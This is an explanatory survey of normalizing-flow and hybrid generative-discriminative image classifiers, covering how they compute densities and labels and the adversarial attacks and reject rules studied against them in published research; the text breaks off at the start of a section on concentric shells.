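# Normalizing-flow and hybrid generative-discriminative classifiers under adversarial attack

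## How a normalizing flow becomes a classifier, and how it is attacked

A normalizing flow is an invertible neural network that turns an image's pixel values into an equally long list of numbers that follow a simple probability distribution, usually a Gaussian. Invertibility lets the network compute an exact probability density for every image, which measures how well the image fits the training data. With class labels added, the same network can sort images into categories. Most flow-based classifiers in the literature on adversarial attacks date from 2018 to 2020.

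An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. Ordinary image classifiers are discriminative, meaning that they learn only p(y|x), the probability of the label y given the image x, and can ignore anything in the image that does not help predict the label. Changes too small for a person to notice can flip their output. A generative classifier instead learns p(x|y), the distribution of images in each class, and uses Bayes' rule to compute the label. A hybrid model uses a shared network to learn both p(y|x) and p(x), the density of the image regardless of its class.

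Researchers hoped that a model of the whole image would be harder to fool, or would at least assign a low likelihood to a doctored image. Some later argued that training for density makes classification less robust. Another view is that the effect depends on how much weight training gives to the density relative to the label. These views are hard to assess without knowing where the density enters the classifier's decision.

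### The density of an image

Take an image x with D input values. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, D is 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072. A flow f maps x to a latent code z = f(x), which also has D values, and whoever designs the model picks a simple distribution p(z) for it. The change-of-variables formula then gives the density of the image:

log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det J(x)|, with z = f(x)

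J(x) is the Jacobian, the D × D matrix of partial derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs. Papamakarios, Nalisnick and colleagues (2019), in *Normalizing Flows for Probabilistic Modeling and Inference*, explain its determinant as a change of volume. A small region around x holds the same probability as the region it maps to, so if the flow expands the region, the density is higher at x than at z. For example, a one-dimensional flow that doubles lengths near x maps an interval of width 0.1 to one of width 0.2, so p(x) is twice p(z).

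Flows can be stacked because the composition of two invertible, differentiable maps is also invertible and differentiable. The layers' Jacobian determinants multiply, so their logarithms add. Training raises the average log p(x) over the training images, usually after adding a little noise to make whole-number pixel values continuous. The standard score is bits per dimension, which is the negative log-likelihood in bits divided by the number of dimensions, D, and lower scores are better.

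Computing the determinant of a general D × D matrix takes on the order of D³ operations, or tens of billions for one CIFAR-10 image. Practical flows therefore use layers whose Jacobian determinants are easy to compute, and two kinds of layer matter for the adversarial literature.

### Coupling layers

Dinh, Sohl-Dickstein and Bengio (2016), in *Density estimation using Real NVP*, built their flow from affine coupling layers. Such a layer splits its input into two parts, x₁ and x₂. It copies x₁ unchanged and uses it to decide how to scale and shift x₂:

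y₁ = x₁

y₂ = x₂ · exp(s(x₁)) + t(x₁)

The functions s and t are neural networks, and the multiplication is elementwise. The inverse reads x₁ off the output, computes s and t from it again, subtracts the shift and divides by the scale. For example, if x₁ = 1, x₂ = 2, and the networks return s = 0.5 and t = 3, then the scale is e^0.5 ≈ 1.65. The layer outputs y₂ = 2 × 1.65 + 3 = 6.30, and the inverse recovers x₂ = (6.30 − 3) / 1.65 = 2. Since s and t never have to be inverted, they can be deep convolutional networks of any complexity.

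The determinant is easy to compute. Since y₁ does not depend on x₂, the Jacobian is triangular, so its determinant is the product of its diagonal entries. These are ones for the copied part and exp(s) for the rest, so the log-determinant is the sum of the outputs of s, which is 0.5 in the example. Each layer leaves half of the values unchanged, so successive layers swap the roles of the two parts. Dinh and colleagues also set aside half of the remaining values at regular intervals and passed only the other half onward to save computation. The latent code consists of all the values set aside and those that reach the end of the flow.

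*Glow* (Kingma and Dhariwal, 2018) refined this design. Each step of its flow applies a per-channel scale and bias, then an invertible 1 × 1 convolution, then a coupling layer. The convolution multiplies the channel values at every pixel by one learned square matrix W, which replaces Real NVP's fixed reshuffling of channels. For a layer h pixels high and w wide, the convolution's log-determinant is h · w · log |det W|, which takes little compute because W has only one row and one column per channel. On CIFAR-10, Glow reached 3.35 bits per dimension, against 3.49 for Real NVP. Many of the classifiers that researchers later attacked are based on these two models.

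### Residual blocks

A residual block, the standard component of image classifiers, computes y = x + g(x), where g is a small neural network. In general nothing guarantees that this has an inverse. Behrmann, Grathwohl and colleagues (2019), in *Invertible Residual Networks*, showed that it does whenever g is a contraction, meaning that its Lipschitz constant is below 1: the outputs of g for two different inputs always lie closer together than the inputs. They enforced the condition by rescaling the weight matrices during training. (The same condition limits how far a block can stretch or shrink distances, a property with its own bearing on robustness.)

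The inverse has no formula, but a short loop finds it. The loop starts with the guess x = y and repeatedly replaces the guess with y − g(x). Each round multiplies the error by at most the Lipschitz constant of g, which is below 1, so the guesses converge exponentially fast.

The Jacobian of the block is not triangular, and its log-determinant is an infinite series in the Jacobian G of g:

log det(I + G) = tr(G) − tr(G²)/2 + tr(G³)/3 − …

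where tr, the trace, is the sum of the diagonal. Random vectors give cheap estimates of the traces. Behrmann and colleagues cut the series off after a fixed number of terms, which introduces a bias. Chen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Residual Flows for Invertible Generative Modeling*, removed the bias by stopping at a random term and weighting up each later term by the inverse of its chance of inclusion. The estimate is then correct on average, at an expected cost of four terms. Their residual flow scored 3.28 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10, where the earlier invertible residual network had 3.45.

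A coupling flow computes the exact density, while a residual flow computes a noisy but unbiased estimate of the log-density. Both compute the latent code exactly in one forward pass, so the noise does not affect it.

### Attaching the labels

A flow trained on images alone has no classes in it. The most direct way to add them is to replace the single Gaussian in latent space with one Gaussian per class, so that an image of class k has a latent code drawn from a Gaussian with mean μₖ and covariance Vₖ. The density of an image given its class is then

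p(x|y = k) = N(f(x); μₖ, Vₖ) · |det J(x)|

and Bayes' rule turns these densities into label probabilities. This is a generative classifier in the full sense. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2019), in *Semi-Supervised Learning with Normalizing Flows*, used it to learn from partly labelled data, with identity covariances and randomly drawn means that stay fixed during training. Ardizzone, Rother and colleagues (2020), in *Training Normalizing Flows with the Information Bottleneck for Competitive Generative Classification*, kept the unit covariances and let training move the means. Mackowiak, Köthe and colleagues (2020), in *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification*, carried the same design over to ImageNet, a much larger collection of everyday photographs. Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*,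 whose experiments are among the most important attacks on flow-based classifiers, gave each class its own variance as well as its own mean.

A hybrid model keeps the single Gaussian and adds a classifier on top of the latent code z. In *Hybrid Models with Deep and Invertible Features* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019), the classifier is a linear model that computes a weighted sum of the entries of z for each class and converts the sums to probabilities. One forward pass yields both p(y|x) and p(x). Nalisnick and colleagues also proposed refusing to classify any image whose density p(x) falls below a threshold. Chen and colleagues built a hybrid too, but their classification branch uses features from several depths of the flow, so it is not a linear function of z. Kingma and Dhariwal had earlier trained an intermediate version, with a class-dependent latent distribution and a lightly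 weighted classification loss, but they used it only to generate images.

Finally, one can train an invertible network purely to classify. Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018) designed such a network in *i-RevNet*, and Behrmann and colleagues found that their invertible residual networks classified about as well as non-invertible ones on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) simplified the design further in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*. Their network has as many outputs as inputs; the first few outputs, one per class, serve as the class scores, and the decision ignores the others. Such a network still has a Jacobian determinant, but no one has fitted a density with it. This makes it a useful control, because any robustness it shows must come from invertibility, not from modelling images.

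| Design | Distribution of the latent code | How the label comes out | What training fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class-conditional flow | One Gaussian per class | Bayes' rule over the class densities | Image density and label |
| Hybrid with linear head | One Gaussian for all images | Linear model on z | Image density and label |
| Invertible classifier | None | Class scores read from the output | Label only |

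### Where the determinant goes

It is natural to assume that a generative classifier consults its image density when it picks a label. For the class-conditional flow, write out Bayes' rule and see what remains:

p(y = k|x) = p(k) · N(z; μₖ, Vₖ) · |det J(x)| / Σⱼ p(j) · N(z; μⱼ, Vⱼ) · |det J(x)|

The flow f is the same for every class, so |det J(x)| is a common factor of the numerator and of every term in the denominator. It cancels:

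p(y = k|x) = p(k) · N(z; μₖ, Vₖ) / Σⱼ p(j) · N(z; μⱼ, Vⱼ)

Izmailov and colleagues classify with this expression, in which the label depends on the image only through z. The Jacobian determinants cancel because all classes share one flow. Some conditional flows instead feed the class label into the coupling layers, which gives each class its own Jacobian, so the determinants no longer cancel.

Now let all classes have the same covariance, and take the identity matrix for simplicity. The log-odds between class 1 and class 2 are

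log p(1|x) − log p(2|x) = (μ₁ − μ₂)ᵀ z − ½(‖μ₁‖² − ‖μ₂‖²) + log p(1) − log p(2)

The term ½‖z‖² is the same for both classes, so it cancels and leaves an expression linear in z. The boundary between two equally frequent classes is the flat surface halfway between their means. A linear head with weights μₖ and bias −½‖μₖ‖² + log p(k) would make the same decision for every image. For a fixed f, the generative classifier and the hybrid are therefore both linear classifiers in z, and all the curvature of the boundary in image space comes from the flow.

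With class-specific covariances, the quadratic terms no longer cancel, and the boundary in latent space becomes a quadratic surface such as an ellipsoid or a paraboloid. Fetaya and colleagues also tried a variant they called a split prior, which reserves a few latent dimensions for the class and lets the distribution of the others depend on both the class and those few dimensions. This allows more complicated boundary shapes. The determinant still cancels in both cases.

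In the equal-covariance case, the gradient of the log-odds with respect to the image is J(x)ᵀ(μ₁ − μ₂), which an attacker can compute in one backward pass of ordinary backpropagation. Invertibility does not hide this gradient. Coupling layers consist of multiplications, exponentials and convolutions, and residual blocks in a flow are differentiated like any other residual blocks. Any protection that flow-based classifiers have must come from how density training shapes f, or from a separate test that uses p(x) to reject suspicious images.

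The designs differ in how they arrange the classes around the boundary. If each class has a Gaussian with unit covariance and the means are a distance d apart, an image that lands on its own class mean is d/2 from the boundary, and training can make d arbitrarily large. A hybrid has less room to separate the classes. If its flow fits the images perfectly, z follows a standard Gaussian, and so does the projection of z onto any single direction. For two equally common classes and a linear head, the median distance from a latent code to the boundary is then only about 0.67 (the median absolute value of a standard normal variable). The pixel change that corresponds to a latent distance depends on how much f stretches that region, and strong stretching near the boundary can make the image distance even shorter than the latent one.

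The density of an image is its latent density times the absolute Jacobian determinant, so a large determinant can make up for a small latent density. Izmailov and colleagues point out that the midpoint between two Gaussians has low latent density, and infer that the decision boundary should pass through regions where real images are rare. This would help detection, since an attacked image has to cross the boundary. Whether the determinant near the boundary is large enough to offset the low latent density has to be tested empirically.

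### The common training objective

Nalisnick and colleagues and Chen and colleagues train their hybrids with the same two-part loss, averaged over the training images:

−log p(y|x) − λ log p(x)

The factor λ is the generative weight. At λ = 0 the density term vanishes, leaving the purely discriminative invertible network. At λ = 1 the loss is the negative logarithm of the joint probability p(x, y), which is plain maximum likelihood. Values in between favour the label. Both groups wanted λ well below 1, because log p(x) sums contributions from thousands of input values while the label is a single choice among a handful of classes. A natural setting is λ = 1/D, which averages the density term over the D input values.

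The class-conditional flow fits the same scheme. By Bayes' rule, log p(x|y) = log p(y|x) + log p(x) − log p(y), and the last term is constant if the class frequencies are known. Maximising the class-conditional likelihood therefore amounts to setting λ = 1. Papers in this tradition often express the same trade-off by weighting the label term instead. Ardizzone and colleagues, for example, multiply it by a factor β, so a large β corresponds to a small λ.

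The determinant drops out of p(y|x), so it enters the loss only through log p(x). Therefore, λ controls how strongly the terms for volume change and the latent distribution affect the training of a network whose classification depends on z alone.

### Budgets

Almost any classifier fails if the attacker can change the image without limit, so an attack result needs a stated limit on the size of the change. The change, δ, is the difference between the attacked image and the original. An L2 budget limits the length of δ, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, to ε (‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε), which allows a big change in a few places or a faint one everywhere. An L-infinity budget limits the largest change in any single input value to ε (‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε), so every value can change, but only by a little.

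Attack success rates measured under different norms or budgets are not directly comparable, and the papers on flows do not all use the same ones. With pixel values scaled from 0 (black) to 1 (white), Fetaya and colleagues used an L2 budget of 1.5 on MNIST, just enough to flip two pixels completely from black to white (√2 ≈ 1.41). On CIFAR-10 their L2 budget was 33/255, or about 0.13. Spread evenly over all 3,072 values in an image, that changes each by roughly 0.6 of one step on the usual 255-step brightness scale, which is too small to see. An L-infinity budget of 8/255 on the same images is a smaller number, but it permits an L2 length of up to 1.74, more than thirteen times as much.

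### Attacks that follow the gradient

Projected gradient descent (PGD) works within a fixed budget. The attacker computes the gradient of the classification loss with respect to the image, takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss, and moves the result back to the nearest permitted image if the step exceeded the budget. The attacker repeats this process, often from several random starting points. Under an L-infinity budget, each step usually changes every input value by the same small amount, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. The older fast gradient sign method takes just one such step, and *Improving Deep Learning Model Robustness Against Adversarial Attack* (2022) describes PGD as its multi-step variant. PGD is also used in the best-known defence, adversarial training. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Madry, Makelov and colleagues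 (2017) trained networks on attacked images instead of the originals, so that the network minimises its loss on the worst inputs the attacker can find.

The Carlini-Wagner attack, or CW, has no budget built in. It searches for the smallest change that works, by minimising

‖x′ − x‖² + c · L(x′)

over candidate images x′. The first term keeps the candidate close to the original. The second, the class term L, falls as the target class gains on its rivals, and the constant c sets the balance between the two. A further parameter κ specifies by how much the target class must lead the runner-up in log-probability. A κ near zero accepts any misclassification, while a large κ demands a confident one. In the illustrations of Mackowiak and colleagues, the latent code of an attacked image first travels across the decision boundary until it has the required lead, and from then on the attack only trims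 the perturbation. The usual way to report CW is either the average size of the successful perturbation or the share of images for which that size stays under a chosen ε.

### The boundary attack

Decision-based attacks use only the model's output label. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge introduced one, the boundary attack, in 2018. It starts with an image that the model already assigns to a wrong class, often random noise or a photograph of something else. It then takes small steps, some straight towards the original image and some sideways in random directions, and keeps a step only if the model still gives a wrong label. The perturbation starts large and shrinks. The search takes many more queries than a gradient-based attack, but misleading gradients do not affect it because it does not use them.

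The search tends to move along the line between the starting image and the original, so its success against a generative classifier depends partly on how the model responds to images halfway between two classes.

### Attacks that also target the detector

A model that computes p(x) can use it to reject an image instead of classifying it. The simplest likelihood test rejects images whose density is too low, and a typicality test also rejects those whose density is too high. An attack that ignores the test may produce an image that the classifier mislabels but the test rejects. Evaluating only such attacks overstates the model's robustness, because an attacker who knows about the test will try to pass it.

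Detection-aware attacks take the detection test into account while searching for an adversarial example. Fetaya and colleagues added a penalty to the CW objective that is zero while the candidate's negative log-likelihood is below the rejection threshold and grows as it rises above the threshold. Mackowiak and colleagues added a detection term with an adjustable weight d, and ran the attack with d = 0, 66 and 1,000 to see how giving more weight to evading detection changed the result.

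The Jacobian determinant does not affect the label, but it is part of log p(x), so an attacker who targets log p(x) has to differentiate through it. This is easy in a coupling flow, where the log-determinant is a sum of network outputs. It is harder in a residual flow, because the log-determinant depends on first derivatives of g, so its gradient involves second derivatives, and the estimate varies randomly between evaluations. An attacker can average over several evaluations, but this takes more computation.

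The boundary attack needs a different adaptation. Fetaya and colleagues treated rejection as one more class, "non-image", and required the model to classify the attacked image as a specific real class. Random noise no longer works as a starting point because the test rejects it, so they started from a genuine image of the target class that the model accepts.

### Gradient masking

A gradient-based attack can fail because the model is robust or because the model's gradients are useless for finding the adversarial examples that exist. The second case is called gradient masking. It occurs when gradients are nearly zero, very noisy or dominated by rounding error, or when the loss surface is so irregular that the local slope is a poor predictor of the loss a short distance away.

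Flow-based classifiers can run into this problem unintentionally. Suppose the class means are drawn at random from a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, which is one way to follow the initialisation of Izmailov and colleagues on CIFAR-10-sized images. Two such means lie about 78 apart. For an image at its own class mean, the log-odds are half the squared distance, or about 3,072, so the predicted probability of the wrong class is about e^−3,072, which rounds to zero in single precision. The cross-entropy loss commonly used in PGD then also has a gradient of zero, so an attack that follows it makes no progress, even if a tiny change to the image would move z across the decision boundary. The CW class term avoids this problem because it uses the difference between log-probabilities, which is linear in z and so has a gradient that does not vanish.

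The practical check is to run different kinds of attack under the same budget. If the boundary attack succeeds where PGD or CW fails, adversarial examples exist but the gradients did not lead PGD or CW to them. The reverse result is less informative, because a decision-based search can get stuck, for example if every route from its starting point to the original passes through rejected images. Fetaya and colleagues concluded that claims about generative classifiers should be tested with a diverse set of attacks, and criticised earlier work on the subject for leaving out the boundary attack.

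## The case that modelling the image makes a classifier harder to fool

The hope that generative training would protect a classifier goes back at least to *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). In it, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy considered the hypothesis that such training constrains a model more tightly, or makes it confident only on real data. They tested the multi-prediction deep Boltzmann machine, a generative network that does its own classification, and found that it was also vulnerable to adversarial examples. They concluded that "the mere fact of being generative is not alone sufficient", but thought that another form of generative training might still help.

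Between 2017 and 2019 several groups took up that possibility with much better density models. They made four distinct claims:

- An attacked image leaves the distribution of real images, so a density model gives it a low likelihood.
- A classifier that has to account for every pixel cannot rely on a few fragile cues.
- An invertible network cannot discard information about the image.
- A model of both image and label can refuse to answer.

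In a classifier with one shared flow, p(x) does not affect the label, so a low likelihood helps only if a separate test uses it to reject the image. Accounting for every pixel and keeping all the information in the image are supposed to make the label itself harder to change, even when the classifier cannot reject any images.

### Attacked images should be improbable

Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, stated the low-likelihood claim most directly: "adversarial examples mainly lie in the low probability regions" of the training distribution. A classifier is unreliable in these regions because it has seen few training images from them. Classifiers trained on the same data have few examples from the same regions, which would also explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another.

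Song and colleagues trained a PixelCNN, a density model that predicts each pixel value from the ones before it, on unmodified CIFAR-10 images. They then attacked a separate classifier, changing each input value by at most 8 of the 255 brightness steps. The attacked images had systematically lower likelihoods under the PixelCNN than the originals. To test whether a new image had been attacked, they counted how many of the N training images were no more likely than it. If that count is T, the p-value is (T + 1)/(N + 1). With 50,000 training images, a count of 499 gives a p-value of about 0.01.

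The attacks in this experiment targeted only the classifier and were not designed to keep the likelihood high. Random noise also lowered the likelihood but reduced accuracy less, so low likelihood alone does not explain why classifiers fail. Song and colleagues also built a defence that moves each image to a more probable one nearby before classifying it. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner reduced the defence's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from a claimed 46% to 9% in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018).

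In *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?* (2018), Li, Bradshaw and Sharma extended the claim to generative classifiers. They assumed that the images of each class lie on a manifold, a thin surface in pixel space, and that attacks push images off it. If an attack makes the model label a picture of a cat as "dog", either the picture has become ambiguous or a perfect generative model would give it an unusually low joint density p(x, dog).

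They proposed three tests based on this reasoning. One rejects an image if −log p(x) is more than a chosen number of standard deviations above its average on the training data. Another does the same for −log p(x, y), where y is the predicted label. The last compares the class probabilities with their average for the predicted class, which helps catch ambiguous images. An image that passes all three should be close to real images of its predicted class, so the prediction should be right.

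The argument depends on an accurate density model, as Li and colleagues acknowledged by assuming one. They did address a weakness in the PixelCNN approach. A separate density model may learn quite different features from the classifier, so an image can fool the classifier and still receive a normal likelihood from the density model. A generative classifier uses the same model to classify the image and estimate its likelihood. Flow-based classifiers share this advantage.

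### Every pixel has to be accounted for

A discriminative classifier can use any cue that separates the classes in the training data. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues attributed this to cross-entropy, the standard classification loss. A network can achieve a low cross-entropy with a few highly predictive features, so training doesn't push it to use every aspect of the image that depends on the class. If those features are faint patterns, an attacker can alter them with a small change to the image.

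Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, proposed checking that the label fits the image's contents: "an image of a bus should contain actual bus features". A model of cats should learn that they have four legs and two pointed ears, and check whether those features could have produced the image. To change the label, an attacker would have to make the whole image a better example of the wrong class, which should take a large, visible change.

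Schott and colleagues used one variational autoencoder, a model that generates images from a short code, for each class. Their classifier scored each class largely by how close its autoencoder's best reconstruction came to the image. A perturbation of length ε can change the image's distance to any fixed reconstruction by at most ε, so the class scores can change only gradually. From this, they derived a lower bound on the size of the perturbation needed to fool the classifier on each image.

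A flow has no such built-in limit, since f can stretch small pixel changes into large latent ones. The argument applies to flows only if their design or training limits this stretching.

### Invertible networks keep all the information

Fetaya and colleagues described another source of hope. Conditional generative models cannot discard any information in the image, "potentially making it harder to fool them". For an invertible network, the point about information is exact. Mutual information I(y; x) measures how many bits the image x reveals about the label y, and an invertible map preserves it:

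I(y; x) = I(y; z)

However, the decision may use only part of z. Let zₛ be the outputs that serve as class scores and zₙ all the others. Then

I(y; x) = I(y; zₛ) + I(y; zₙ | zₛ)

where the last term is what zₙ adds once zₛ is known. Take ten equally common classes, so that the label carries log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits. The class scores might contain all 3.32 bits on the training data, and so might the remaining outputs. The last term is then zero and the classifier is perfect, even though it ignores a second, complete set of evidence. If an attacker corrupts the cues behind the scores, that evidence may survive in zₙ without affecting the decision.

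In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues therefore did not rely on invertibility alone. They added a second classifier to predict the label from zₙ, and trained the main network to make it fail. They also added a likelihood term on zₙ to stabilise training and help separate zₙ from zₛ. zₛ keeps all the label information if the second classifier cannot predict the label at all, and if the change in the data neither makes zₙ more informative nor creates cues that work only in combination with it. Their experiments tested changes that alter an image's content without altering the scores, and cues present only in training. They did not test the small perturbations of a PGD or CW attack.

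### The option to refuse

A discriminative classifier's probabilities always sum to one, so it can be confident about an image that resembles nothing in its training data. A hybrid model can check p(x) first. The rule that Nalisnick and colleagues proposed in 2019 rejects an image x when

p(x) < τ, where τ = minᵢ p(xᵢ) − c

The minimum is over the training images xᵢ, and c is an adjustable margin. The model outputs p(y|x) for an image it accepts and p(y), the probability of each class before seeing any image, for one it rejects. With ten equally common classes, p(y) is 10% for each.

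Schott and colleagues had used a gradual version of the same idea. They added a small constant to each class's score before normalising, so the class probabilities approach equality when the image is unlikely under every class.

Nalisnick and colleagues intended their rule for inputs "unlike the training data", and they tested it by training models on MNIST digits and showing them images of letters from NotMNIST. They measured uncertainty by the entropy of the predicted probabilities, which for ten classes is at most ln 10 ≈ 2.303. With no generative weight, the average entropy on the letters was only 0.130. With λ = 0.01/D and the reject rule, it was 2.300, as one would expect if the rule rejected nearly all the letters. The error rate on digits rose only from 0.67% to 0.73%.

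The task was harder with photographs. For models trained on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the unfamiliar inputs were CIFAR-10 images. As λ increased from 0.1/D to 10/D, the entropy on those images rose from 1.153 to 2.143, but the error on house numbers also rose, from 4.86% to 7.27%.

None of these experiments includes an adversarial attack. The word "adversarial" appears only in "virtual adversarial training", a technique Nalisnick and colleagues used when most labels were missing. They warned that their rule was "not guaranteed to work in all settings", because earlier studies, including one of their own, had found that some generative models gave unfamiliar images higher likelihoods than familiar ones. Their only remark about robustness to input variations even supports giving the generative part less weight, since they interpreted a smaller λ as a penalty on the flow's sensitivity.

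The threshold is also lenient. It lies at or below the density of the least likely training image, so a single odd training image can make it very low. An attacker who starts from a typical image can lower its density to that of the least likely training image without the rule rejecting it. The stricter threshold of Li and colleagues, based on the mean and standard deviation, allows a smaller drop in density but rejects more genuine images.

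An attacker can also try to make the classifier refuse legitimate images. *Adversarial Robustness of Flow-Based Generative Models* (2019) describes attacks that produce normal-looking images with low likelihoods under Glow and Real NVP, and a classifier that rejects low-likelihood images could refuse them.

### Why undetectable errors should be rare

Fetaya and colleagues explained why one might expect a good generative classifier with a reject rule to be robust, before arguing that it need not be. To fool such a classifier, an attacker needs an image from S, the set of images that the model accepts and confidently mislabels. The model accepts only images with a density of at least τ, so if S has total probability m under the model, its volume is at most m/τ. Since m cannot exceed one, the reject rule alone limits this volume to 1/τ. An accurate model should make m small, which limits the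 volume further.

A discriminative classifier has no comparable limit. It may rarely make confident errors on real images, but it can make them across a large part of the space of possible pixel values, which training barely covers. Schott and colleagues found such errors easily by using gradient ascent from random noise to create unrecognisable images that an ordinary network classified as a digit with at least 90% probability.

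Suppose the attacker can change an image by a distance of at most Δ. The attack can succeed only on an image within Δ of S. If S is tiny, the region within Δ of it should also be small and contain few real images. Fetaya and colleagues reject this last inference because, in high dimensions, widening a small set even slightly can make it much larger.

### The early evidence

Schott and colleagues' classifier had the best early result. It kept 80% accuracy on MNIST against all their L2 attacks with perturbations of up to 1.5. An ordinary convolutional network kept 8%, and an adversarially trained one kept 35%.

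Li and colleagues tested several classifiers based on variational autoencoders and found the generative ones generally more robust than the discriminative ones. But on MNIST, PGD with an L-infinity budget of 0.3 still reduced the accuracy of their four generative classifiers to between 2% and 30%. On a two-class version of CIFAR-10 (airplanes and frogs), their accuracy was 67% to 84% at a budget of 0.05. To check for gradient masking, Li and colleagues also ran an attack that estimates gradients from the model's outputs, and it was much less effective than PGD. This is reasonable evidence that the gradients were informative, though they did not run the boundary attack. They also said they were not claiming robustness to all possible attacks.

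Neither group had a competitive classifier for natural images. Li and colleagues' pixel-based generative classifiers stayed below 50% accuracy on the full CIFAR-10 task, and a preliminary version of Schott and colleagues' MNIST classifier reached 54%. Schott and colleagues suggested flow-based models as one possible improvement, but the encouraging results under attack had all come from other kinds of model.

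In later work on flows, Ardizzone and colleagues mention robustness to adversarial attacks as a main advantage of an earlier discriminative method, the variational information bottleneck, but list robustness among the "aspects that we do not examine in this work". Mackowiak and colleagues report that generative classifiers "are said to" be more trustworthy, then test the idea on ImageNet and find that attacks need larger perturbations but still succeed.

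| Work | Model | Position on small-perturbation attacks | Attacks tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues, 2017 | PixelCNN beside a separate classifier | Claimed and measured low likelihood | Several gradient-based attacks on the classifier |
| Li and colleagues, 2018 | Variational autoencoders | Claimed and measured greater robustness, with limits | PGD, CW, transferred attacks and others |
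| Schott and colleagues, 2018 | Variational autoencoders | Claimed and measured robustness on MNIST | Broad set, including the boundary attack |
| Nalisnick and colleagues, 2019 | Hybrid flow | No claim; proposed refusal for unfamiliar inputs | None |
| Fetaya and colleagues, 2019 | Class-conditional flow | Described the hope and tested it | CW and boundary, with detection-aware versions |
| Ardizzone and colleagues, 2020 | Class-conditional flow | Explicitly left unexamined | None |
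| Mackowiak and colleagues, 2020 | Class-conditional flow | Reported others' claims and tested them | CW, with detection-aware versions |

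## The case that likelihood training works against robust classification

The arguments for protection all assume an accurate density model, and researchers usually judge accuracy by likelihood. Fetaya and colleagues (2019, published at ICLR 2020) argued that likelihood is a poor guide here. A model can come within a small fraction of a nat of the best possible likelihood and still confidently misclassify inputs that lie near almost half of all images. (A nat is the unit of log-likelihood under natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.) They concluded that likelihood-based modelling and robust classification "may fundamentally be at odds", although they proved something narrower.

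### How little the label counts

Training a class-conditional flow by maximum likelihood raises the average of

log p(x, y) = log p(x) + log p(y|x)

If a model predicts every label with certainty, the second term is zero. If it instead guesses uniformly over the C classes and p(x) stays the same, the second term becomes −log C. Ignoring the label therefore lowers the log-likelihood by at most log C, which for ten classes is ln 10, or about 2.3 nats.

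Fetaya and colleagues trained a flow on CIFAR-10 that scored 3.53 bits per dimension, or about 7,500 nats per image (3.53 × 3,072 × ln 2). The label accounts for about 0.03% of that.

| Quantity on CIFAR-10 | Nats per image | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Negative log-likelihood of the flow | 7,517 | 3.53 |
| Improvement from Real NVP to Glow | 298 | 0.14 |
| Gap between classes for 99.999% confidence | 13.8 | 0.0065 |
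| Cost of ignoring the label | 2.3 | 0.0011 |

The step from Real NVP to Glow, an ordinary advance in density modelling, was worth about 130 times as much likelihood as the label.

The gap in the third row is the amount by which the correct class's log-density must exceed that of each of the other nine classes. A gap of ln(10/10⁻⁵) = ln 10⁶ ≈ 13.8 nats limits each of the other classes to a probability of at most 10⁻⁶, which leaves the correct class with at least 1 − 10⁻⁵. (The paper gives the gap as about 6, which fits the same calculation in base-10 logarithms.) Such a gap adds little to the training objective. Raising the confidence in a correct label from 90% to 99.999% improves the log-likelihood by only 0.105 nats, and a flow can gain as much by improving its fit to each of the 3,072 input values by 0.00003 nats.

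A model can have a high log-likelihood even if almost everything it generates is noise. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (2015) describes a mixture that draws 1% of its samples from an excellent density model and 99% from white noise. The mixture's log-likelihood is at most ln 100 ≈ 4.61 nats below that of the excellent model, while the differences between real models of CIFAR-10 can be thousands of nats.

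The gradients tell a similar story. In a class-conditional flow with unit covariances, the two parts of the loss have these derivatives with respect to the latent code z, leaving the determinant aside:

from −log p(x): Σⱼ p(j|x)(z − μⱼ)

from −log p(y|x): (z − μᵧ) − Σⱼ p(j|x)(z − μⱼ)

Gradient descent on the label term pushes z away from the means of rival classes, while descent on the density term pulls z towards them. When the two terms have equal weight, these effects cancel and leave a gradient of z − μᵧ, which pulls z towards its own class mean regardless of where the other means lie. Ardizzone and colleagues describe this as the absence of a "repulsive force" between classes. Reweighting the two terms restores some of the repulsion.

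A likelihood-trained model that matched the true joint distribution exactly would also give exact label probabilities. Classification suffers when the model has limited capacity and is still many nats from the true distribution, because almost any improvement in modelling the pixels then raises the likelihood more than an improvement in predicting the label. In one trial by Fetaya and colleagues, a class-conditional PixelCNN++ trained on likelihood alone labelled only about 25% of CIFAR-10 images correctly.

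A later model classified much more accurately with the same objective. Zimmermann, Schott and colleagues (2021), in *Score-Based Generative Classifiers*, used a network that learns to reverse a gradual noising of the image and receives the class as an extra input. It computes likelihoods with a continuous-time version of the change-of-variables formula. With no separate classification loss, it reached 95.04% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 3.11 bits per dimension, close to the 95.42% of an ordinary discriminative network. The label still accounted for only 2.3 of the roughly 6,600 nats per image. So the log C argument explains why likelihood training can produce a model that makes little use of the label, but a strong enough model can still learn to use it. Despite its high accuracy, the model misclassified all 216 images in a test sample under PGD with an L-infinity budget of 8/255.

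### The concentric shells

Fetaya and colleagues used an earlier result about spheres to construct a counterexample showing that even a near-optimal likelihood does not guarantee robustness.

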